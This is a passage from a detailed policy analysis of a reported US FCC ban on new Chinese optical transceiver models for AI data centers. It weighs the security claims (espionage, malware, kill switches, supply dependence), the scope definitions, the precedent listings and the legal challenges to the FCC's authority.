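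The Chinese makers all issued brief public statements. Innolight said the FCC had issued no document. Eoptolink said it was monitoring the situation and could not verify the report, and TFC, another Chinese optical supplier, said it was assessing the possible impact, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026). None of the statements addressed the security allegations. Innolight had an added reason to be careful after it was added to the 1260H list in June.

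Innolight said on 6 November that shipments of its 800G and 1.6T modules had kept growing in the third quarter, Guancha reports. It also said that orders from its main customers covered almost all of 2027, and that some customers had given it firm requirements for 2028. Innolight had reason to stress this to calm shareholders, but the orders suggest that large buyers had not abandoned it three months after the first report. Some may have ordered early because they feared a ban.

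Innolight's full order book protects it only if it can deliver. Its authorized 800G models look fairly safe for 2027, but an order for an unauthorized model would be worth little once a ban took effect. Innolight is already developing 3.2T modules and sending samples of some next-generation products to major customers. A ban on new models would most threaten sales of these products.

Both companies are also expanding factories in Thailand, which would help them if Washington restricted modules by where they are made, but not if it restricted them by who owns the manufacturer. A rule based on location would also affect the modules that Applied Optoelectronics, an American company, makes in Ningbo, so it and its Chinese rivals could each prefer a definition that hurts the other.

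## The case for the ban and the evidence on security risk

The ban's supporters include the House Select Committee on China, led by Republican John Moolenaar, and several Washington researchers and consultants. They argue that Beijing could use Chinese transceivers to steal data, plant malware or shut data centers down, and that American AI should not depend on a rival for an essential part. Press coverage tends not to distinguish between these four arguments. Theft, malware and sabotage would all require someone to tamper with the modules or their firmware, while dependence is a problem even if no one does. The public evidence is strongest for dependence and weakest for data theft.

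### The supporters and their reasons

The House committee objects to the company behind the modules. It said in a social media post that a Pentagon-listed company such as Innolight "should not be wiring America's data centres" and urged the FCC to "move forward", according to a November Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Innolight is on the Pentagon's 1260H list. A University of Southern California guide explains that the list covers companies that the Chinese military owns or controls, and companies that contribute to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of putting civilian industry to military use. The Pentagon does not have to find a fault in a company's products to list it, so Innolight's listing is not evidence of one.

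The committee's interest in the technology is partly commercial. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Encourage Restricting Advanced Photonic Semiconductor Technology to China* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024) describes a letter in which the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat warned the commerce secretary about China's silicon photonics industry, which makes optical parts with chipmaking methods. They also called for more support for American innovation in the field.

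The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology policy think tank, focuses on dependence on Chinese suppliers. Its *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) reports that a single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips contains nearly 18,500 transceivers and that eight of the world's ten largest suppliers are Chinese. Energy companies, telecom operators and ordinary businesses rely on the same parts, so a cutoff would do damage well beyond AI. Reuters also cites an FAI report that found Coherent and Lumentum lack the scale to replace the Chinese vendors. That finding helps both sides, because it shows how deep the dependence is and how painful a ban could be.

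FAI had backed the FCC's approach before, in a dispute over Chinese drones. In March 2026 it filed comments with the FCC opposing an attempt to undo an earlier expansion of the Covered List.

Nate Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère argue most forcefully that Chinese transceivers could be used for sabotage. They founded the consultancy Horizon Advisory and are senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. In Real Clear Defense's *Electro-Industrial Stack Vulnerabilities* (2026), they write that a manufacturer can put malicious firmware in every module it ships, and that this firmware could contain kill switches to shut down data centers or introduce malicious code into AI training systems. They wanted the Pentagon to list Innolight and Eoptolink partly to warn American customers off the two companies and so draw investment to "trusted alternatives".

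Their argument assumes that Beijing could get a private company to cooperate. An earlier article in Real Clear Defense (2025) claims that Innolight and similar component makers owe their rise to state backing, feed data to the government and "ultimately operate at its direction". China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organizations to assist state intelligence work, so a company might find it hard to refuse, but the law is not evidence that Beijing has used this power on a transceiver maker. Innolight would also have a lot to lose. FAI reports that it earned 87% of its 2024 revenue outside China, and American customers would be unlikely to keep buying from a company they had caught sabotaging them.

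### Acting before the equipment spreads

Supporters also argue that a ban would cost less now than later. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies said in August that the supply chain should be secure from the start. Reuters reported that China hawks in the administration wanted to avoid a repeat of Huawei, whose equipment American carriers had to remove from their networks. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) raises the same problem, saying that parts from companies on the Covered List remain in thousands of authorized devices across the country.

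The Huawei case shows how expensive it can be to act late. In 2022 the FCC estimated that removing and replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, mostly from small and rural carriers' networks, would cost about $4.98 billion. Cignal AI puts all the Huawei equipment ever deployed in the United States at about $150 million, though the FCC's figure also includes ZTE equipment and the work of replacement.

Transceivers are much easier to remove than the radios on a cell tower. A technician can pull one out by hand, and operators replace them anyway when they move to a faster generation. Replacing old modules is therefore less of a burden than replacing old Huawei gear, provided that someone can supply the new ones.

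Chinese suppliers are becoming harder to displace. Cignal AI estimates that Innolight's share of world revenue from optical components for data networks rose from 25% to 34% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, when it earned $2.6 billion from them. Sales of each generation of products fund the factories and build the experience it needs to win orders for the next. The market is also growing quickly. *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, which opposes the ban, cites a forecast by the research firm Yole Group that annual transceiver sales will rise from $23 billion in 2025 to $112 billion within five years. If that is roughly right, American data centers have yet to buy most of the modules they will be using in 2030. This is a good argument for acting early, but it concerns market share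 and would apply equally if the modules posed no security risk.

The administration adds that import bans bring factories back to the United States. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said on 30 September that the Covered List process was "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*). In November a White House official credited recent FCC actions with billions of dollars of investment and thousands of jobs.

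The White House claim has a plausible mechanism, because companies seeking a conditional approval must submit a plan to manufacture in the United States. But the claim is hard to check without a list of projects, and submitting a plan doesn't mean a factory is operating. Some of the investment might have happened anyway, since American transceiver makers were already expanding to meet AI demand. The drone and router listings covered foreign production in general, which gave companies a reason to build in the United States, whereas a ban on Chinese modules alone would give them as much reason to build in Malaysia as in Texas.

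### What is inside a module

A high-speed transceiver has lasers, photodetectors and a signal processor that handle the data. It also has a microcontroller, a very small computer that sets the laser's power, monitors the temperature and reports faults. Customers can often update the microcontroller's firmware after installation. Cisco (2026) advertises "flexible firmware upgrades" for its data center optics.

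Two separate connections link the module to the switch or server. The data connection carries users' traffic, at 100 gigabytes per second in an 800G module. The management connection is far slower, typically up to about one megabit per second. The switch uses it to read the module's temperature and optical power, change its settings and load new firmware. Most modules of this generation follow the Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS), a standard from the Optical Internetworking Forum, an industry body. Under CMIS the switch starts every exchange. A module can signal that it needs attention, but it can send the reason only when the switch requests it.

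Cignal AI relies on this design when it concludes that "there is no bona fide security risk". It argues that a transceiver has no management connection to the outside world and cannot store or analyze the data passing through it. The equipment that manages the transceiver is not Chinese. Huawei, by contrast, sold equipment that carriers managed remotely and that made decisions about traffic.

Cignal AI describes a transceiver that works as designed, whereas supporters of the ban worry about one that someone has altered. The design still matters because it shows how much an attacker would have to change, which depends heavily on the attacker's goal.

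### Stealing data

To steal data, a tampered module would have to identify something valuable, copy it and send it out of the data center. A module's normal signal processor cleans up the stream of symbols passing through it without interpreting the contents. Counterpoint Research notes that these processors usually come from Broadcom or Marvell. A malicious module maker would therefore probably have to alter an American chip or find room for another one.

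Getting the data out would be even harder. The management connection leads only to the switch, and at one megabit per second it would need more than nine days to send one second of an 800G module's traffic. The module might instead insert extra messages into the main data stream, but these would have to pass through other switches and any firewalls to leave the data center, and the network that links AI processors during training often has no direct route to the internet.

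This kind of copying is difficult but possible. In the 2010s JDSU, the company from which Lumentum was later spun off, sold a transceiver with an extra chip that copied selected messages and sent the copies across the network for analysis. This legitimate tool for diagnosing faults ran at one gigabit per second, 1/800 the speed of today's common modules, but it fit inside an ordinary plug-in module. An attacker wouldn't need to copy everything, since a password or an encryption key contains very little data.

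Encryption is a better defense than the volume of traffic. Cignal AI points out that hyperscalers often require MACsec, a standard for encrypting Ethernet links. The switch or network card encrypts the data before it reaches the transceiver, and the switch or card at the other end decrypts it after it leaves the second transceiver. Neither transceiver has the key. MACsec also attaches a code to each message that lets the receiving device reject anything a transceiver has altered or added. A compromised transceiver could still observe the amount and timing of traffic, and probably the addresses of the machines at each end of the link.

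MACsec does not protect all traffic, however. Cignal AI says hyperscalers specify it "in many cases", and smaller operators may use it less. It also does not cover InfiniBand, a different networking technology that many AI clusters use. Some of the traffic on those links will have other encryption, but operators rarely publish how much.

The people quoted in the trade press mostly doubt the spying claim. Fierce Network wrote that it is "not very easy to exfiltrate data" through transceivers. Both vendors it interviewed guessed that the government's real aim was to remove a chokepoint, though neither claimed inside knowledge.

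The consultants Schuman interviewed for Network World disagreed about the security risk. Aman Mahapatra, chief strategy officer of the consulting firm Tribeca Softtech, called a transceiver "a comparatively dumb device" and the near-term espionage risk from current Chinese modules "thin". Mahapatra said companies would be responding to headlines if they shifted their security budgets toward this threat and away from risks in their software suppliers and login systems. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, thought fears of data leaks and malware should be taken seriously because modern modules have firmware, memory and management interfaces. Tsukerman also listed compromised updates, false diagnostic readings and delayed replacements as dangers.

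Mahapatra and Tsukerman disagree less than they seem to, because Mahapatra was talking about spying by modules already on sale, while most of Tsukerman's examples concern disruption or future firmware. Mahapatra is more convincing on data theft, since an attacker who wanted data from an American cloud company would usually find it easier to target the company's software or its employees' accounts.

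### Planting malware

Picarsic and de La Bruyère suggest that a module could insert malicious code into an AI training system. To do this through the data connection, the module would have to alter traffic so precisely that the receiving computer accepted the result. Encryption such as MACsec would expose the change. Without such encryption, the module would still need to recognize the right data in a stream of 100 gigabytes a second. Damaging data at random would be much easier, but would probably cause errors and failed training runs rather than give an attacker control.

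The management connection is another possible route for an attack. A switch has to read the information a module reports, so a hostile module could exploit a flaw in the switch's software. Many kinds of plug-in device create this risk. Switch makers can reduce it by checking what a module sends and limiting what the software that reads it is allowed to do. These defenses would help against a tampered module from any country.

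The newer CMIS 5.4 standard also includes authentication of modules with signed keys, according to *Orange Man Attempted Chinese Transceiver Ban* in the investor newsletter irrationalanalysis. This can help a buyer detect a counterfeit, but it doesn't address the threat that supporters of the ban describe, in which the genuine manufacturer is the attacker and holds the keys.

### Shutting a data center down

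Sabotage would be much easier than theft, because the module would only have to stop working, not interpret traffic or send data out. Its microcontroller could disable it by turning off the laser. Encryption would not prevent this, because it protects the data on a link but does not keep the link running. The attacker would still need a way to make many modules fail together, such as a hidden instruction in the firmware.

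The damage could be severe. Suppose one maker had supplied a third of the 600,000 transceivers in the cluster of 100,000 processors, and all of its modules failed at once. A link goes down if the module at either end fails, so the cluster would lose a third of its links if the operator had always used the same brand at both ends, and five-ninths if it had mixed brands at random. Training on the whole cluster would stop in either case. Replacing the 200,000 failed modules would have taken about a month of Applied Optoelectronics' entire production capacity in August 2026, and an attack would presumably hit many data centers at the same time.

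Flavio Villanustre, the chief information security officer of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told Schuman that "appropriate testing and quality controls" would be more reasonable than a blanket ban. Testing can find careless flaws and unexpected parts, but it is less reliable against code designed to stay dormant, and a later update can change firmware that has already passed.

A kill switch would also work only once, because American companies would find the cause, remove the remaining modules and stop buying from the manufacturer. Beijing would therefore have little reason to use it in ordinary times, but might accept those consequences in a war or a crisis over Taiwan. The weight given to sabotage should depend mostly on how likely such a crisis is, which engineers cannot determine by examining modules.

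A ban on new models is an odd remedy for the risk of a kill switch, because it would leave existing modules in place and let companies keep buying authorized ones. The risk would fall only as operators upgraded. Supporters can reply that removing all the existing modules at once would itself shut down data centers, and that the first step is to stop adding to the problem.

### Depending on a rival

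Beijing could also disrupt American data centers by stopping exports of transceivers, which no inspection can prevent. Sameh Boujelbene, a vice president at Dell'Oro Group, told Fierce Network that Chinese companies have few positions left in AI hardware as large as the one they hold in transceivers. China set a recent precedent for using control of a supply as leverage when it restricted rare earth exports in 2025.

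A supply cutoff would be less sudden than sabotage, because installed modules would keep working. Operators would have to wait for parts for new data centers and would slowly run out of spares. The risk of losing American customers and chips should deter Beijing, but the threat of retaliation did not stop it from imposing rare earth controls.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, has proposed assessing Chinese products separately for immediate security risks, longer-term risks to data, and dependence on Chinese supply. Applying this framework to transceivers would help officials avoid treating evidence of one risk as evidence of another. For example, China's two-thirds share of the market is strong evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the firmware.

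### No documented case

None of the ban's named supporters has pointed to a compromised Chinese transceiver, and there appears to be no publicly documented case of one in a data center. Schuman called the concern valid but "hypothetical at the moment". Science and Technology Daily complains that Washington has offered no evidence for its claims. That is fair based on the public record, although the Chinese state newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so.

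The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring, because module firmware is usually proprietary, few outsiders examine it, and a dormant kill switch would leave no trace in normal use. The government may also have classified evidence. If it lists transceivers through the interagency body, the written determination should at least give the reasons, as the ones on inverters and robots did in July.

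In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server boards made by the American company Supermicro. The story deserves caution because Apple and Amazon firmly denied it and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards.

Evidence about other Chinese technology does not show that optical transceivers are a security risk. In August 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP published an investigation of Chinese telecom companies that still operate in the United States. It found unusual internet routing that coincided with notable hacks sponsored by the Chinese state. Routing is a reasonable concern with telecom companies because they help decide where internet traffic goes, but a transceiver only passes traffic along a fiber between two fixed points.

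### The charge of protectionism

Some critics think security is a pretext. Techdirt's *Trump’s Bumbling, Racist Anti-China Protectionism Extends To Data Centers* (2026), an opinion piece by Karl Bode, argues that the administration's restrictions on Chinese technology mainly raise prices and cause market chaos. Bode would let Chinese products compete while strengthening privacy, labor and consumer protection. The independent analyst Carmi Levy asked in Schuman's article whether the ban was "little more than a performative stunt", and said that banning Huawei and ZTE had not made Canada safer. The Chinese embassy told Reuters that Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese companies.

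Bode overstates parts of the case. Bode describes a plan to remove all Chinese hardware from American data centers, but the reported measure covers new transceivers. Bode also writes that Congress never finished funding the removal of Huawei equipment, but Congress authorized the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024. Levy's comparison with Canada proves little because nobody knows what would have happened there without a ban.

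Supporters do not really deny that they want to help American industry. Picarsic and de La Bruyère argue that Chinese companies won their position with enormous subsidies, so buyers were never choosing in a free market. They also argue that security requires other suppliers to exist, which makes creating demand for those suppliers part of security policy. Goel and colleagues, the Holland & Knight lawyers, similarly describe the FCC as the leading edge of "security-driven industrial policy". The supporters' argument is coherent, but a government could use it to justify protecting almost any industry. The White House makes the charge of protectionism easier to believe when it defends the FCC's bans by citing investment and jobs.

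Cignal AI concluded that nobody would benefit from a transceiver ban in the short term. It argued that American companies such as Lumentum, Broadcom and Coherent already sell the most profitable components and do not want to assemble modules. Contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet could gain, but they would first need to invest heavily and have some confidence that Washington would not reverse the ban. This analysis somewhat understates the gains, since Applied Optoelectronics told investors that interest in American manufacturing would help it. Still, if the main purpose were to protect an industry, one would expect that industry to push harder for the ban.

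The wording of a listing would be better evidence of the motive for a ban than anything either side has said so far. A ban limited to modules from companies under Beijing's influence would fit the security arguments fairly well. If the FCC instead restricted all foreign-made transceivers, as it did with drones and routers, it would shut out Japanese and Taiwanese makers that have no obligation to Beijing, and the charge of protectionism would be much harder to rebut.

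## How broad the ban would be

The reported ban would cover new models of "Chinese optical transceivers", and the FCC would have to define both parts of that phrase. It could define "Chinese" by who makes a module, who owns that company or where the module is made. It could limit "transceiver" to a finished plug-in device, or extend it to the lasers and chips inside and to newer designs that have no separate module. Depending on these definitions, a data center operator might lose a few suppliers or nearly every source of new models.

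### What would make a transceiver Chinese

A Chinese-owned company could design a new module in China and assemble it in Thailand, using a signal processor from Broadcom and lasers from Lumentum. This arrangement could become common, because Innolight and Eoptolink are both expanding in Thailand.

The FCC's oldest approach is to name companies. Congress wrote the entries for Huawei and ZTE, which cover both companies and their subsidiaries and affiliates. If a transceiver entry named the owner of the Thai factory, the FCC could not authorize the module. If the entry named only Innolight and Eoptolink, a smaller Chinese company could still sell a nearly identical product. This rule would be the easiest for buyers to follow, since they would only have to check each supplier and its affiliates against a list.

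A broader rule would cover every company under Chinese control, and the FCC already has wording for one. Its July order (FCC 26-50) describes a June 2026 rule that bars new undersea cable systems from using principal equipment made by any entity that a foreign adversary owns or controls, or that is subject to its jurisdiction. Similar wording would cover the Thai module. It would probably also cover the modules that Applied Optoelectronics makes in Ningbo, because a subsidiary in China is subject to Chinese jurisdiction even if its parent is American. Buyers would have to investigate the ownership of every supplier, including joint ventures.

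If the rule depended only on where final assembly took place, the Thai module would be legal and the Ningbo modules would not. Chinese makers could then serve American customers from Thailand, and buyers might notice little beyond a period of tight supply. But "production" can mean more than assembly. The national security determination on routers also included design and development, so under similar wording a module designed in China would count as Chinese wherever it was assembled.

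The broadest option would cover everything produced outside the United States. The FCC proposes to count a product as foreign unless it meets the Buy American standard for a "domestic end product", which requires that it be manufactured in the United States and that domestic parts make up more than 65% of its component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. Even a module assembled in Texas might fail this test, because the signal processor is one of its more expensive parts, and Broadcom and Marvell have their chips made mostly in Taiwan. The standard has exceptions for some off-the-shelf products, which might help such a module qualify.

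The table applies each definition to new models of the Thai module and of modules from two American-owned factories, assuming no exemption.

| Definition of a banned module | Chinese-owned, made in Thailand | US-owned, made in China | US-owned, made in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by a named Chinese company | Banned if the list names its owner | Allowed | Allowed |
| Made by any company under Chinese control or jurisdiction | Banned | Probably banned | Allowed |
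| Assembled in China | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Any major stage in China, including design | Banned | Banned | Allowed if designed elsewhere |
| Produced outside the United States | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Arnold & Porter wrote in September that the ban would probably cover any foreign-produced transceiver, including American designs assembled abroad, if officials follow the pattern of recent listings. Reuters, however, has consistently described a ban on Chinese devices. A ban on all foreign transceivers would also be much harder to carry out, because the United States makes so few that nearly every new model would need an exemption. The narrower ban therefore looks more likely, but the FCC's recent listings are a good reason for buyers to plan for the broader one too.

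The security argument better supports a ban based on who makes the transceivers than one based on where they are assembled. A Chinese-owned factory in Thailand could load the same firmware as a factory in China, so a rule about the place of assembly would do nothing to prevent a kill switch. Such a rule would help more against a supply cutoff, since Beijing has less power to stop shipments from a Thai port than from a Chinese one.

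### Chinese parts and American labels

If the ban covered only finished modules, American makers could keep buying Chinese parts. If it also covered lasers and chips, data center operators would need to know where each important part of a module came from, not just who made the module, and a supplier might lose the right to sell a new model because of one subcontractor. One vendor told Fierce Network that most lasers come through China. If that is right, a ban on parts could also hurt the American module makers it is supposed to help.

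The drone listing shows how officials might write such a rule. It covered foreign-made flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors as well as complete drones. The FCC later said the listing applied to components designed mainly for drones, so a general-purpose camera could still get an authorization. Under the same reading, a transceiver ban might cover a laser designed for 1.6T modules but not an ordinary power chip.

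The ban would cover modules made by a listed Chinese company even if they were sold under an American brand. The FCC decided in 2022 that rebranding does not change the status of listed equipment, and in October 2025 it added that a device can have more than one producer. Network vendors often put their own names on modules that other companies make, so customers of American brands could lose products too. In July the FCC also listed a US company, Digitalsystem Technology, over alleged links to China, according to Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026).

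A Chinese design that an American company manufactures and controls is harder to classify. Eagle Electronics, an American maker of communications modules, asked the FCC not to treat a product as foreign merely because its original design was. Its proposal would require a US company to have exclusive control of the design and firmware, block anyone else's updates, and obtain an independent security evaluation. Telit Cinterion, another module maker, wanted a definition that included anyone who designs a device, signs its firmware or controls its updates.

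Eagle's version could allow an American transceiver factory to license a Chinese design and write new firmware for it. This could add supply faster than designing a module from scratch, and it would remove the Chinese company's easiest way to plant a kill switch. The FCC has asked for comments on both proposals.

### Plug-in modules and co-packaged optics

Some newer switches use co-packaged optics (CPO), which put the optical parts beside the switch chip instead of in a plug-in module. If the FCC defined a transceiver as a plug-in device, a Chinese company could still supply optical parts for these switches. A definition based on function, such as converting electrical signals to light and back, would be more likely to cover those parts.

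Under a functional definition, Chinese optical parts could make a whole switch ineligible, because co-packaged optics are built into the switch. An operator would then need a different switch rather than another brand of module. The choice of definition will matter more if the ban begins with a later generation of transceivers, since co-packaged optics may be more common by then.

Officials have already tried to prevent one such workaround. The current entry for power inverters covers both those that contain a part for remote communication and those designed to accept one, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the ban by selling the part separately.

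### What the FCC adopted in July

FCC 26-50 is the closest thing to an official text on transceivers, but it combines a final rule with a much longer set of proposals. All three commissioners approved it on 22 July (FCC news release, 2026).

Under the final rule, the FCC will refuse to authorize a device containing a logic-bearing component from a company on the Covered List if it would refuse the same device made entirely by that company. A component counts as logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and timing signals above 9,000 cycles per second, or if it uses radio-frequency energy to process data. Housings, cables and simple resistors do not count. A transceiver almost certainly counts, because it contains a signal processor and a microcontroller. A bare laser probably does not, because it does no digital processing.

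The document mentions optical transceivers in two parts but does not propose to ban them in either. The final rule mentions them only in the FCC's summary of supporters' comments. The Hudson Institute's Feith and Sobolik listed "semiconductors, IoT modules, optical transceivers, and printed circuit boards" as components that an attacker could exploit, and the analyst Chris McGuire gave a similar list. In the proposals, the FCC itself names transceivers as a "critical" component whose origin applicants might have to disclose.

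The final rule applies only to companies identified as producers on the FCC's list. The FCC declined to cover every company controlled by a foreign adversary, citing a lack of support in the record, but left the question open. The rule also does not apply to companies merely because they make a product that the FCC lists by location.

How much the July rule added to a transceiver entry would therefore depend on the entry's wording. If the entry covered transceivers made in China, the rule would add nothing. If it covered transceivers made by Innolight, the rule would also block another company's transceiver that contained an Innolight circuit board. If it covered all of Innolight's communications equipment, the rule could block a new switch with Innolight optics built in.

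Trade groups objected to the component rule before it passed. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, said "logic-bearing hardware" was too vague for companies to tell which equipment the FCC would refuse. ITI called such categories "overbroad and unworkable". The consumer electronics group CTA asked for a targeted approach based on what a component does, and CTA (2026) later asked for reasonable transition periods. In response to the complaint about vagueness, the FCC adopted a definition close to its existing one for digital devices. The rule took effect after only 30 days, but the FCC exempted pending applications.

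CTIA also wanted to limit the rule to parts that can redirect users' traffic or read its contents. The FCC refused, arguing that a compromised chip could lie dormant for years and then disrupt communications without reading any data. The same reasoning would support listing transceivers as a sabotage risk, even if officials accepted that the devices are poor tools for spying.

These groups filed their comments months before anyone reported a transceiver ban, so their objections to the component rule are not positions on the ban. The FCC's cost estimate doesn't apply to the ban either. The agency put the one-time cost of the July rules below $300 million, partly because it expected the component restrictions to affect only a small fraction of the market. That assumption would be wrong for transceivers if the FCC listed Innolight and Eoptolink, which together hold more than 60% of the market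 for the fastest modules.

### What the FCC only proposed

One proposal would bar devices containing any component from a listed company, and the FCC asks whether it could legally include screws and nails. Earlier in the same document, the FCC rejected such a rule for now, saying the rule could raise prices and cause shortages. Another proposal would extend the ban to software and firmware. A transceiver maker could then lose authorization for future models because of code licensed from a listed company.

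The FCC also proposes to require a full list of each device's parts, including who made each one and where. It has had trouble checking claims about origin. In July it ordered a drone company, Odyssey Robot, to show why it should keep its authorizations after it allegedly made false claims that its drones were American-made. The FCC learned of the problem only because the company had voluntarily named an American assembler, which denied making the drones. A location-based ban on transceivers would depend on similar claims from factories in Asia.

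Buyers could also have trouble proving that an older Chinese model was authorized before a ban. Plug-in transceivers do not transmit radio signals on purpose, so their makers can normally declare that a product complies without applying to the FCC. The agency keeps no register of these declarations, so a buyer might have to rely on the supplier's records. The FCC proposes to create a public register and to require formal certification for every product in a listed category.

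In its September comments on these proposals, INCOMPAS argued that the meaning of "produced by" should stay close to the national security determination behind each entry. Otherwise, the FCC could widen a ban just by redefining the term.

It is unclear whether FCC 26-50 is connected to the reported ban. The commission adopted it about two weeks before Reuters' first story but did not mention a plan to list transceivers, and the press reports do not show that officials wrote the component rule to prepare for such a listing. The two are worth considering together because the rule would make a listing of named companies more powerful, but that does not show they were planned together.

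### Why a September report said transceivers had escaped

On 15 September, the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES reported in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee, 2026) that Chinese transceivers had avoided American curbs. The article opens by linking this to the new rule on components from Covered List companies, which took effect on 8 September, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*. DIGITIMES most likely chose the headline because Innolight and Eoptolink were not on the list, so the rule did not restrict their products.

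DIGITIMES had given nearly the opposite impression five weeks earlier. Its summary of Li (2026), in *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers*, described an "emerging framework" that also covered software, design ownership and production location. Much of that framework was only proposed. The two headlines are both defensible if the August one refers to the direction of FCC policy and the September one to the rule in force. Neither concerned the import ban that Reuters had reported, so the apparent reprieve in September did not mean officials had dropped that ban.

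### Drones, routers, robots and inverters

The FCC's recent listings suggest that a listing's scope can change considerably after publication. Crowell & Moring's *Firewall Up* points out that the December 2025 drone listing applied to all foreign production, not just production in adversary countries. About two weeks later, after a new Pentagon determination, the FCC exempted drones on a Pentagon list of cleared models and those that met the Buy American standard. The exemptions were due to last a year but now run until January 2028.

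Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) notes that the router entry of March 2026 also depends on where a product is made. But it covers a narrower range of products, because officials limited it to consumer-grade routers intended mainly for homes. The FCC then settled borderline cases in an FAQ, which includes mobile hotspots, for example, but excludes industrial and enterprise equipment.

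A similar limit would be awkward for transceivers, because telecom operators and ordinary businesses use many of the same modules as AI data centers. Sellers could evade a ban on modules intended for data centers by labeling the same products for telecom use, while a ban covering every use would affect many buyers who have nothing to do with AI.

A functional definition can include unexpected products. The July robot entry, for example, covers ground-based mobile devices over 4.4 pounds that work at a distance from their operator and combine a sensor, a network connection and control software. That includes robot vacuums, pool cleaners and lawn mowers as well as humanoid robots.

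The FCC added foreign-made connected inverters to the list on 28 July, then narrowed the entry on 20 August after another determination from the Pentagon. According to Arnold & Porter, the list now covers only inverters that can connect to the utility grid and that have, or can accept, a means of remote communication. Buyers who canceled orders for off-grid inverters in the first three weeks would have done so unnecessarily.

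Industry lobbying may therefore still matter after a transceiver ban is issued. The FCC can clarify a term itself, as it did for routers, but it needs a new determination from a security agency to exempt a class of products. Companies seeking an exemption would have to persuade the Pentagon or another national security body.

The reasons officials give will also affect the scope. The router determination cited a supply chain vulnerability as well as cybersecurity, according to Covington's *FCC Adds Routers Produced in a Foreign Country to Its Covered List* (2026). A broad ban becomes more plausible if the transceiver determination emphasizes dependence on imports, because that can justify listing products from friendly countries, which fear of Chinese tampering cannot easily do.

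Officials are granting the waivers that let makers keep updating older models more quickly than before. Drone makers waited a month for waivers, while router makers received theirs on the day of the listing. In May the FCC extended the waivers to some updates that reduce a device's measured performance, according to Pillsbury.

### Conditional approvals in practice

Conditional approvals have made the FCC's broad bans less severe for some companies. The first specific drone models received them in March 2026, about three months after the listing. The first router makers, Netgear and Adtran, waited only about three weeks and received theirs on 14 April. Amazon and its subsidiary eero followed on 22 April. Arnold & Porter says router approvals have continued almost monthly.

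Amazon, which is on that list, is also among the companies lobbying against the transceiver ban, Reuters reported on 18 November. It knows from experience that an exemption is possible. But eero is Amazon's own product, so Amazon could disclose the supply chain and promise changes in manufacturing. It would depend on the manufacturer to make that case for transceivers it buys from another company.

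If the FCC banned all foreign-made transceivers, conditional approvals would largely determine which new models American data centers could buy. Coherent and Lumentum would have a good chance of getting approvals for modules made in Asia, since they are American companies with expanding US operations. But a delay of several weeks could lose them orders when a new generation of transceivers was coming into use, and an approval that expired after 18 months would make long contracts riskier.

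The Thai module in the earlier example would have much poorer prospects. Its owner would have to disclose its own ownership and the module's parts, and present a plan to manufacture in the United States. If the owner were Innolight, it might be asking the Pentagon for an exemption while on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The owner might also be able to apply to the Department of Homeland Security, as router makers can, but past approvals give little reason to expect a different answer.

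*FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States*, by the law firm Fenwick, advises retailers to check how their contracts would deal with a denied approval. Data center operators could take similar precautions now by writing contracts for future modules that state who bears the loss if the FCC refuses a model and let the buyer accept an older one.

### The dispute over the FCC's authority

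Critics argue that the FCC is turning its power over radio-frequency emissions into a general power over imported technology. In the Law360 article, lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke write that the agency appears to be stretching its authority in untested ways. They contrast the FCC with the Commerce Department's technology supply chain office, which has explicit power over the import, installation and use of technology from companies that a foreign adversary controls. That power would suit a ban on Chinese transceivers, but the office has imposed no new restrictions in President Trump's second term.

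The House Select Committee on China supports the ban, but Law360 quotes its August report on Chinese telecom companies as saying that the FCC's rulemakings were exploring "the outer limits of its authority". The committee called for new legislation in response. In comments published by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, the institute's president criticized the router ban and argued that the FCC's earlier action against Huawei and ZTE was more targeted and better able to survive a legal challenge.

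Defenders reply that the FCC has little choice once the security agencies have acted. Digital Liberty's *FCC Adds Foreign-Made Routers to Covered List for National Security Reasons* makes this argument for the router ban, noting that the 2019 law requires the agency to list equipment when national security experts identify an unacceptable risk. The FCC adds that the law covers equipment "otherwise posing an unacceptable risk", as well as equipment that can redirect or read traffic. It cites several appeals court decisions that allow it to consider national security when it judges the public interest.

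This reply is more convincing for a listing than for the component rule, because the FCC based that rule partly on its own technical judgment and its general powers over radio devices.

Opponents could also dispute whether transceivers count as communications equipment. The 2019 law concerns equipment essential to advanced communications service, which mainly means broadband. Opponents could argue that a module linking two processors in a private AI cluster provides no such service. The government could answer that broadband networks use the same kind of module, and that the law covers the equipment wherever a customer installs it.

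Both sides can cite *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. FCC* (2024). In that case, the D.C. Circuit held that Congress had ratified the contents of the Covered List in a 2021 law, so Hikvision could not contest its place on the list. A transceiver entry would come years after that law, so the same reasoning would not obviously protect it. The court also found the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" too broad and sent it back to the agency, which adopted a new one only in July 2026. Hikvision has since challenged the October 2025 rules on components, as a court filing published by the FCC (2026) shows.

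The 2024 case suggests that a court could narrow an overbroad definition and leave the rest of a ban in force. Buyers would have to follow the disputed wording while the case was pending unless a judge suspended it.

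## Whether other suppliers could replace Chinese transceivers, and at what cost

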